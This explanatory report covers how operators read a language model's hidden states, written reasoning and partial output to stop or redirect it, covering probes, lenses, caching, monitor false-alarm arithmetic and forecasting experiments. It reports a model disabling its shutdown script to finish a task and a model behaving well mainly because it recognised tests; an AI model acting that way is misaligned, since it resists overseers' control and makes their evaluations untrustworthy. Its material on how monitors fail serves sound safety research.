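# Reading a language model's intermediate states in order to stop or redirect its output

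## What happens between the prompt and the finished output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a long answer can take thousands of them. Between receiving a prompt and writing the last token of its answer, the model passes through many intermediate states, each made up of everything it has computed or written up to that point. Some of these states are plain text. Others are lists of numbers that people can't understand just by looking at them, and interpretability is the field of research that tries to work out what those numbers represent.

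If people could read intermediate states reliably and quickly enough, they could step in before a model finished a harmful answer or took a damaging action. Detecting a problem, stopping the run and correcting its course are separate tasks, and doing one well does not guarantee the others. For example, a monitor can detect the problem only after an AI agent has deleted a file, and stopping a run in time still leaves the user without an answer.

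### One prompt, one token at a time

Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on a site that hosts openly released models, traces the unfinished sentence "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" through Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that anyone can download. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, a list of numbers usually several thousand long. From then on, the model holds one such vector at every token position, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

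Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and the vectors pass through them in order. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a second block, which processes information within each position. Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than replacing the vector. At the position of "has", the vector initially represents little more than the word itself. Later layers add information implied by the rest of the sentence, such as that the animal is a spider and that the sentence probably calls for a number of legs.

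After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed matrix, which gives one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three tokens existed and that "eight", "a" and "no" had scores of 5, 3 and 2. Their probabilities would come to about 84%, 11% and 4%. Ordinary software outside the model then draws one token at random in those proportions. (A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw.) If the draw gives "eight", the software appends it to the text, and the procedure starts again with "FACT: the animal that spins webs has eight" as the input. The loop ends when the model produces a special end marker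 or reaches a length limit.

The surrounding software runs the loop, so whoever operates that software can stop it after any token. Because the software draws each token at random, even a perfect reading of the last vector gives only the odds for the next one. If the draw had picked "a", the sentence might have continued towards a quite different but equally true statement about spiders.

### What the intermediate states look like

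A language model's hidden states are vectors, one for each token position and layer. A text of 1,000 tokens passing through 34 layers produces 34,000 vectors, each with thousands of entries, and a concept is usually spread across many entries. Researchers therefore read the vectors with tools instead of directly. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect a single property, such as whether a passage is in Spanish. Another is the lens, a fixed mapping that turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words.

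Hugging Face tried two lenses on the spider prompt. The simpler one, the logit lens, treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It gave tentative continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers that the article displays, then "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the way later layers transform the vector. With it, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. So a word that is not in the prompt appears partway through the computation, before the model has produced any answer. The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since everyone knows in advance which word to look for. The Anthropic researchers also found that readouts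 from roughly the first third of a model's layers were noisy and largely uninterpretable.

A model's written reasoning is far easier to read than its internal activations. Many current models write a chain of thought before the answer, in which they restate the question, try approaches and check results. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a model might write out the successive divisions before giving 21. The model generates this text one token at a time, just as it generates the answer, and each token becomes input for what follows, so the reasoning can affect the answer. Length is the main obstacle for a human reader. According to OpenAI, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. At roughly three words for every four tokens, 25,000 tokens would take an ordinary reader more than an hour.

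Partial output is the part of the answer that the model has already written, such as half a sentence, half a program, or, when the model can use software tools, a request to run a command. Many services stream it to the user as the model writes. By default, though, Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the interface for following its hosted agents, sends an agent's text only after the model request that produced it has finished, so a person watching can't stop a message halfway through. Developers must turn on a preview to see the text sooner.

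### Pausing and resuming

Taken literally, the loop described above would have the model process the entire text again for each new token. A 20-token prompt and a 50-token answer would require 2,225 token computations, almost all of them repeats. Attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones, so adding a token does not change the hidden states of earlier tokens.

Serving software therefore keeps the reusable results. At each layer, attention computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and later positions use these to draw information from that token. The software stores the vectors in the key-value cache. The model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. After that, as an animation in Oakland University's *KV-Cache* shows, it processes only one new token per step while the cache grows. In the small example, the total falls from 2,225 token computations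 to 69.

This arrangement makes it easy to pause a text-only run after any token, keep the cache, and resume later from the same place. If the cache is gone, the system can rebuild it from the weights (the learned numbers that define the model) and the tokens so far, which takes more computation but loses no information. llm-d's *Tiered Prefix Cache*, documentation for an open-source serving system, describes two options for when graphics memory runs out. The system can discard a cache and recompute it on a later request, or move it to ordinary memory, disks or network storage and fetch it back. vLLM (2026), another serving system, copies the data to the host computer's memory first and from there to slower storage. On Microsoft's *prompt caching* service, the standard cache typically disappears after 5 to 10 minutes without use, while an extended option keeps it for up to 24 hours.

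Resuming from the text after a pause may not reproduce exactly what the model would have written without the pause. Rounding can differ slightly between computations, and the random draws may differ too, though their probabilities are the same. If someone altered the hidden states before the pause, the text alone will not restore the alteration. Editing the text can also require more computation, because OpenAI reuses a cache only where the opening stretch of the prompt matches exactly. An edit near the beginning therefore forces the model to recompute everything after it.

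Agents, which are models that use tools to search the web, edit files or run programs, are harder to pause. Each tool call already interrupts the writing, since the model has to wait for the result before it can continue. The software can pause the text for any length of time, but prices, inboxes and shared files keep changing, so the agent may resume with a plan that no longer fits the situation. Anthropic partly addresses this by saving the agent's sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which it works, whenever a session goes idle. The saved copy includes the file system and installed packages, but it doesn't capture anything outside the sandbox, and restoring it can't recall an email that the agent has sent.

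### Halting and redirecting

Halting means ending or pausing a run before it finishes. The crudest form doesn't require reading the model's intermediate states. In Google's *Gemini thinking*, a model that reaches its output token limit while reasoning stops there, possibly with an empty answer. Other forms depend on a person's decision. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* function ends a running response only if the developer started it in background mode. Anthropic's agents accept an interrupt, which stops the model's writing immediately but can take longer to apply while tools are running. They can also pause before a tool call and wait for the user to allow or deny it. This pause is useful for control because it comes before the action rather than during it.

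Redirecting means changing a run's course while it continues. Unlike stopping a run, it requires the person who intervenes to know what should happen instead. It can be done in two ways.

The familiar way to redirect a model partway through its output is to add an instruction or edit what it has written so far, so that it continues from the changed text. Ordinary users can already add instructions: TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes an "Update" button for adding context or corrections during a response. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes a similar feature for developers using the GPT-6 models. The server queues the new instruction, finishes the current piece of output and any tool work already running on OpenAI's side, and then starts a new response that includes the instruction. Output the application has already received doesn't change,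 and earlier actions are not undone. A correction sent just as a tool starts to run is therefore too late to affect that tool's work.

The other way to redirect a model's output is to change its hidden states during generation. Interpretability researchers call this steering. OpenAI uses the same word for adding text, but from here on this report uses it only in the researchers' sense. In many experiments, a concept behaves roughly like a direction in the space of vectors, so adding the right vector strengthens the concept and subtracting it weakens it. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant". The answer changed from 8 to 6, although the prompt stayed the same.

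### Who can read which state

Access depends mostly on who runs the model.

| Who | Hidden states | Written reasoning | Partial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider of a commercial service | Can read and change | Can read and change | Can read and change |
| Someone running an open-weight model on their own machines | Can read and change | Can read and change | Can read and change |
| A user of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's current models through their services | No access | At most a summary | Can read what the service sends |

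Open-weight models, such as Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, are those whose weights the developer has published. Developers can also read gpt-oss's raw chain of thought, which it writes to a separate channel. OpenAI notes in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models do not offer this. People who use an open-weight model through somebody else's server commonly get the reasoning text but not the hidden states. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, reports in *Reasoning Tokens* that most models and providers return the reasoning.

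The three largest American developers do not return their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI withholds it for all its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and sends a summary only to developers who ask for one. Google returns only the final output by default, with optional summaries that can arrive while the model is still working. Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, sets out the most detailed rules. No Anthropic setting returns the raw chain of thought, and recent models return a summary only if the developer requests it. Some of those models may refuse a user who tries to get the reasoning into the answer itself. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI describes its limits on reusing reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

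All three companies do return the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that a developer can send it back with the next request and the model can continue from it. The developer can't read the reasoning in this form, and most editing is prevented too. Anthropic requires the reasoning blocks in the latest message to come back exactly as the model generated them. Its models from Claude 4.6 onwards also reject prefilling, which let users choose the opening words of a reply by supplying a half-written answer. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops a piece of reasoning if the developer has inserted or rewritten anything before it.

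Outsiders mostly redirect a commercial model by adding instructions, and they have to trust a summary of its reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes that summary, so a user who wants to stop a run because of something in the reasoning is relying on a second model's paraphrase and can't check it against the original.

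## Theory: what a reading must achieve before control can rest on it

A person who could read a model's intermediate states perfectly still couldn't know what the model was going to write, because of the random draw at each token. The weights and the text so far fix only how likely each possible continuation is. If *x* is the text so far and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the tokens of one possible continuation, its probability is

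P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *x*) = ∏ₜ P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The chance that the run goes wrong is the sum of these probabilities over every continuation that contains the harmful answer or action. Even a perfect reading would yield only this probability. For an agent, estimating it also requires guesses about the outside world, since the weights don't determine what a web page or a colleague's reply will contain.

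Suppose an agent is clearing disk space, and at its 500th token it has a 5% chance of choosing the wrong folder to delete. A perfect reading just before that token gives 5%, and one just after it gives close to either 0 or 100%. Better interpretability can't make the earlier reading more certain, because the token hasn't been sampled yet. In other runs, the agent's written reasoning may already contain a firm plan to delete the wrong folder. The chance may then be 99% several hundred tokens before the choice, so an early warning can be almost conclusive.

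A mere probability can still justify stopping. Let *H* be the cost of letting a bad run finish, *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one, and *p* the chance that the run is bad. Stopping is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If losing the folder is 100 times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is about 1%, and a reading of 5% justifies stopping the agent. If it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold is about 9%, and the agent should continue. Stopping runs at a reading of 5% will, on average, interrupt 19 harmless runs for each bad one.

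### Running the model ahead

An operator can estimate *p* without any interpretability by pausing the run, having the model write, say, 100 separate continuations from the same point, and counting how many turn out badly. If the true chance is 5%, the count will usually fall between about 1 and 9. If none of the 100 is bad, the true chance could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a chance of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 continuations, none of them bad.

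So sampling ahead works well for likely problems but badly for rare ones. It also takes a lot of computation. Looking 200 tokens ahead in 100 continuations means generating 20,000 tokens for a single check, whereas a probe does a small calculation on a vector the model has already computed. For agents, sampling ahead also requires a copy of the environment in which deleting a file or sending an email has no real consequences.

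Sampling has another weakness that more computing power won't fix. Someone or something must still recognise the harm in the sampled text. If a model is about to write a program with a deliberate, well-concealed flaw, the 100 sampled programs may all look fine. Hidden states might contain evidence of the concealment that the programs lack. A method that reads hidden states therefore has to use less computation than sampling or provide something that the sampled text doesn't. This comparison fits the advice in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) to begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the chain of thought, and develop complex ones only after those fail.

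Any method of controlling a model by reading its intermediate states must meet six requirements: enough lead time, few false alarms, coverage of problems nobody foresaw, causal relevance, an intervention that has the intended effect, and stability when the developer retrains the model.

### Lead time

If a model writes 80 tokens a second and four tokens make about three words, it writes about 3,600 words a minute. That is 15 times as fast as an adult who reads 240 words a minute. If a monitor raises its alarm 200 tokens before the harmful passage, the warning lasts 2.5 seconds, in which the adult could read about ten words.

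A person can therefore decide only if the alarm pauses the run. The 200 tokens then hardly matter, because a single token of warning is enough as long as the software waits for the monitor's result before it shows the text or carries out the action. A service can also create lead time by holding back the latest 200 tokens from the user, which delays the output by 2.5 seconds.

### False alarms

Long runs turn tiny error rates into large ones. Assume that a monitor checks every token, that each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off the alarm, that these errors are independent, and that a run lasts 20,000 tokens. The share of harmless runs with at least one false alarm is

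1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Under the same assumptions, keeping the share down to 0.1% of runs would require an error rate of about 1 in 20 million per token. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because errors may cluster. A harmless passage about poisons may set off the monitor at many tokens in a row, so fewer runs would contain errors for the same error rate per token. Still, the rates per token and per run can differ so much that an error rate is of little use without saying which one it is.

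When bad runs are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can also be false, even if it seldom flags a harmless run. If 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, then in a million runs it would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 8% of its 1,090 alarms would be correct.

Catching more of the bad runs would barely help, since even if the monitor caught all 100, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at the original catch rate, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 0.009% of harmless runs, an elevenfold reduction.

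Whether a monitor that is wrong in 92% of its alarms is useful depends on what happens after an alarm. Under the stopping rule above, automatic halting is worthwhile if a bad run does more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless stop. That is plausible for an agent with access to a company's payment system and much less so for a chatbot that helps with homework. The alarm can also trigger a slower and more expensive check instead of a halt. If that check caught 90% of the bad runs sent to it and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, 81 correct alarms and about 10 false ones would remain. This calculation again assumes independent errors, which is optimistic if both checks read the same hidden states.

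### Problems nobody foresaw

A probe can detect only the kind of thing its training examples contained. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would score very well on a test made of such admissions but miss strategic deception entirely.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary. People can often interpret those features, so the team expected classifiers built on them to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for a different task, discovering things that nobody was looking for.

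In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes a hidden state in prose and another tries to rebuild the state from the description, so no one has to choose the categories in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that found cases where the model represented its situation as a test without writing so. Independent methods confirmed the findings. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects that the describing model can make up the very thoughts that a monitor is supposed to catch, which adds a new source of false alarms.

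Any claim about coverage also depends on which texts the researchers examined. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had yet tried. Good results on ordinary text are weak evidence about those situations.

### Information that is present but unused

A property is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the hidden state of new examples better than chance. It is causally used if changing the part of the hidden state that represents it changes what the model writes. A property can be decodable without being causally used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions included traits of the user, such as a likely occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. But if the user has asked for the square root of 144, the answer is 12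 whatever the user's occupation. A probe could predict occupation with high accuracy in that conversation even if occupation had no effect on the output.

Individual neurons show the same gap on a small scale. A neuron here is a unit in the second block of a layer. It computes one number, how strongly it fires, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore describe it by what makes it fire or by what it adds, and the two descriptions may differ. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, that adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a prompt about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name, so someone with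 only that description would be unlikely to guess what the neuron does to the output.

The obvious way to test whether a model uses some part of its network is to switch that part off and see whether the output changes. A change shows that the model was using it, but no change is ambiguous. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so a neuron may contribute to an answer even if the model still gives that answer without it. Google DeepMind's team mentions a related problem called self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate for the disabled one.

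Some recent tools aim at causal relevance more directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement of the Jacobian lens that fits separate mappings to different clusters of hidden states and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, it found the intermediate variables that a model uses in its reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether steering with that feature will change behaviour.

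A monitor that only raises an alarm can rely on a signal that accompanies the harmful behaviour without causing it, as long as the two keep occurring together. Similarly, a falling barometer is a good reason to take an umbrella, although pushing the needle back up won't keep the rain off. But the correlation may break in a new setting, and people who don't know why it held will have no warning.

### An intervention with the intended effect

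A tool that is good at detection is not necessarily good at correction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open-weight models and tested them for both uses. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they worked about as well as trained methods for steering.

A correction can also hide a problem while appearing to fix it. Shone and Dunlap examined several methods of "unlearning", which retrain a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. The models' scores on questions about the subject fell, as intended, but most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Unlearning happens before a run and steering happens during one, but both can fail in this way. If steering removes the signal that the monitor reads and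 leaves the behaviour in place, the operator is worse off than before, because the monitor no longer detects the behaviour.

Anyone who corrects a run therefore has to check that the unwanted behaviour has gone, that the model still does the rest of the task properly, and that the improvement comes from the intended change and not from a side effect. Google DeepMind's team calls this last check a core difficulty in its field, even when there is plenty of time to study the result. There may be no time for it during a run, so the correction has to be tested beforehand on similar runs.

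### Stability after retraining

Developers often replace and retrain their models, and a reading method that worked on one version may not work on the next. A probe is trained on one model's vectors, and a model trained from scratch arranges its vectors differently, so its operator has to train a new probe. Finetuning, a lighter form of retraining, may change the vectors less. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during the original training, though they studied models that researchers had deliberately given odd behaviours such as hidden triggers.

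If a monitor reads only a model's written reasoning, the same monitor may miss problems in a newer model that it would have caught in an older one. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

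Every new model needs fresh measurements. The share of bad runs that a monitor catches is particularly hard to measure because bad runs can be rare. If only 1 run in 10,000 is bad, 100,000 ordinary runs will contain about ten bad ones, and testers would still have to find them. Testers therefore have to produce bad runs on purpose and hope that real ones look similar.

### Why halting needs less than redirecting

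| Requirement | Halting | Redirecting |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | A pause before each action can supply it | The run must also be at a point where a correction can still help |
| Few false alarms | Essential if every alarm ends a run | Depends on how much the correction disturbs a harmless run |
| Coverage | The monitor must notice that something is wrong | Someone must also know what is wrong and what should happen instead |
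| Causal relevance | Unnecessary while the correlation holds | Necessary for steering, less so for added text |
| Intended effect | Ending the loop always ends the text | Needs testing for each kind of correction |
| Stability | Recheck the alarm | Recheck the alarm and the correction |

Halting a run is simpler than redirecting it, mainly because the same action works for every problem. An operator can halt the run after an alarm for fraud or sabotage without understanding how the model arrived there. To redirect it, the operator would need a different correction for each problem and evidence that each one works.

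This advantage shrinks when an agent is partway through a task. Stopping it after it has removed the old version of a database but before it has installed the new one may do more damage than letting it finish. Redirecting has the advantage that it can be mild. A reminder to ask before deleting anything barely disrupts a harmless run, so an operator can tolerate far more false alarms than if each one ended the run.

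### How much understanding is enough?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether meeting these requirements takes a near-complete account of how a model works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the field's goal as something like a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. With such a scan, monitoring would not require a predefined list of problems, and researchers could see which information the model was using instead of inferring it.

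For years the main obstacle was that individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts wherever they don't interfere. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network, typically with a sparse autoencoder that only approximates the original activations.

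*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated ones.

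A neuron can output positive or negative values, and each sign is called a pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining irregularity to neurons extending what they detect. For example, one neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. If neurons are legible, researchers can study the model's computation directly instead of through an approximation. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

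Later work supports part of it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In their test of sparsity on one Qwen model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons at each layer and token raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

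Larger models may be harder to follow, though. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a person trying to follow a computation has many more neurons to deal with.

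Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that neurons may be free of superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, which a model can use to store extra information with some interference. This matters for control because most probes, lenses and natural language autoencoders read the residual stream, where interference could affect their readings even if neurons are free of superposition.

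Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% probably measure different things. Someone could know what most neurons mainly do and still be unable to explain how thousands of them together produce a particular decision. Cammarata also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

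The opposing camp prefers to build narrow tools and judge them by how well they work. Google DeepMind's team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed hidden states. The team now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody could say what a given reconstruction error meant in practice. It recommends testing methods on concrete tasks, such as uncovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model.

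Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved impeccably in them. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They derived the vector from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better. The researchers were able to repair the test with only a very incomplete picture of what was going on inside the model.

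In another of the team's cases, reading the model's text was enough to find a correction that worked, without using hidden states. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its chain of thought suggested that the instructions to finish and to allow the shutdown were in conflict. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. However, the team had time to experiment between runs.

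Google DeepMind's team also thinks that complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. Besides superposition and self-repair, it cites models' growing dependence on sampling, long conversations and tool calls, which means researchers have to explain a process far more complicated than a single pass through the layers. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued full understanding, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

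The best argument against this shift is that breakthroughs may come from research whose practical benefits nobody could predict. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of their theories before developing them, and considering only plans that would bring benefits within ten years. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to continue with it, but expects researchers to be drawn to it anyway.

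For halting, the pragmatic side has the better case. Lead time and false alarm rates can be measured without a theory of the mechanism, and a monitor for a known problem can be good enough to stop a run even if nobody can explain the signal it relies on. The argument is weaker for unforeseen problems, because a narrow tool's test results cover only what the testers thought to include. A near-complete account could in principle fill that gap, but a catalogue of neurons with one main job each is not yet enough, because the account would also have to explain how those neurons act together in situations that no one has tested.

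## Experiments that forecast the output from hidden states

The earlier hidden states contain signs of what the model will write, the more lead time a monitor can get from them. Researchers have measured how early these signs appear for rhymes, refusals, tool calls, multiple-choice answers and events in stories. Most used a forecasting probe, which takes the hidden state at one point in a text and predicts something that comes later.

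### Training and testing a forecasting probe

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on four open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They chose six behaviours with two possible outcomes each, such as whether the model refuses a request, or whether it sides with a user whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong.

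For each prompt, they sampled ten responses and split them into sentences. After every sentence, they had the model finish the response ten more times from that point and counted how often the behaviour occurred. If the model complied with a request in seven of the ten, the label for that sentence was 70%. The probe learned to predict the label from the hidden state **h** at the end of the sentence:

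*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*)))

Training sets the vector **w** and the constant *b*, and the compute-intensive sampling happens only at this stage. The researchers used 100 prompts per behaviour for training and another 100 for testing. Depending on the model and the behaviour, the probes identified the more likely outcome 64–91% of the time, with the highest score on refusals.

Even 91% accuracy is far too low for detecting a rare problem, because nearly all the alarms would be false. Accuracy alone doesn't show that hidden states are worth reading, because simpler methods may forecast just as well. If a prompt asks for bomb-making instructions, a classifier that sees only the prompt can predict a refusal. Once the written reasoning contains "I should decline", anyone who reads the text so far can predict it too. The model's own output probabilities can also be used for forecasts,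 and they take little extra compute. A useful probe has to beat all of these methods. Kortukov and colleagues' probes beat random guesses and the average of each dataset, but neither baseline uses the text, so the scores don't show whether the hidden states contained anything that a careful reader would have missed.

They trained a second set of probes as developers commonly train detectors, only on final answers, where the behaviour has already happened. During the reasoning, these probes forecast the outcome much less accurately than the first set, although the gap narrowed towards the end. A probe that detects refusals or flattery well in a finished answer can therefore be poor at predicting them in advance.

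### How far ahead?

For ordinary text, probes on hidden states can predict the exact words only a short distance ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had open-weight models continue 1,200 passages of general text and trained probes to predict tokens up to eight places ahead. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens, or about six words, the probes did no better than a list of the most common tokens.

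Probes also forecast only a short way ahead when a model reasons in writing. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on 12 kinds of task, including parity, in which the model must work out whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. They trained a small Qwen model on these tasks, and it counted through the sequence in its reasoning. After it counted the second-to-last digit, the probe forecast the answer with 51% accuracy, about the same as chance. After the last digit, accuracy was 97%. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the answer could have appeared in the hidden states much earlier if the model had computed it in advance.

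On questions about common knowledge, by contrast, the probe often recovered a rough version of the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks, this early forecast was less accurate than the answer the model gave when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

Xu and colleagues also tried to forecast how long the reasoning would be. Their forecasts seemed to work well for parity only because longer sequences take longer to count, and the prompt shows how long the sequence is. The forecasts were poor in a path-finding task where the length of the input doesn't indicate the length of the reasoning.

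The researchers' probes beat the model's output probabilities at predicting whether a chain of reasoning would reach the right answer. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The best method based on output probabilities averaged 0.60, and the probe averaged 0.69 when the researchers used its five most confident readings from each chain. But those readings came mostly from near the end of the reasoning, so they would give little warning.

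Hidden states may forecast the general course of a text further ahead than its words. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models write 500 stories each. GPT-6 Sol then marked 23,355 main events and assigned each one or more types: a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Human judges accepted 92% of the events in a sample of 30 stories. At the end of each event, a probe predicted the types of later events.

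In all four models, the probes did better than the base rates for at least four events ahead, about a third of an average story. Jung and colleagues then trained predictors on vectors that a separate model produced from the same text. The probes reliably beat these text-only predictors only for the next event. That makes sense, because a reader who has just seen two friends quarrel can also expect their friendship to change later.

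The probe had a modest advantage in forecasting the next event. The researchers scored forecasts by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method ranks true cases above false ones. In OLMo, one of the four models, forecasting from base rates scored 0.47, the better text-only predictor 0.61 and the probe 0.70. Events were 344 characters apart on average, or roughly 60 words, which a model writing 80 tokens a second produces in about a second.

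### Decisions that come before the reasoning

A choice between two actions can show up much earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests along with lists of available tools, and recorded whether the model called a tool. Their probe predicted this from the hidden state just before the first token of reasoning. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both test sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set.

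The accuracy of the forecasts fell soon after the reasoning began and recovered to nearly 100% by its end. The early forecast agreed with the final one in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, either the probe had misread the early state or the model's decision changed during the reasoning.

The prompt probably explains much of the early accuracy. If someone asks for a song and the list of tools contains no music player, most readers would expect the model not to call a tool. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the hidden states contain a decision the model has already made or only facts from the prompt that make the decision predictable.

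To test whether the signal affected the decision, the researchers computed the average difference between hidden states that preceded a tool call and those that didn't, then added this vector to the model's hidden states or subtracted it. At the strongest settings, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. Vectors from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play songs. With the vector added, it generated reasoning that the user must have wanted the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

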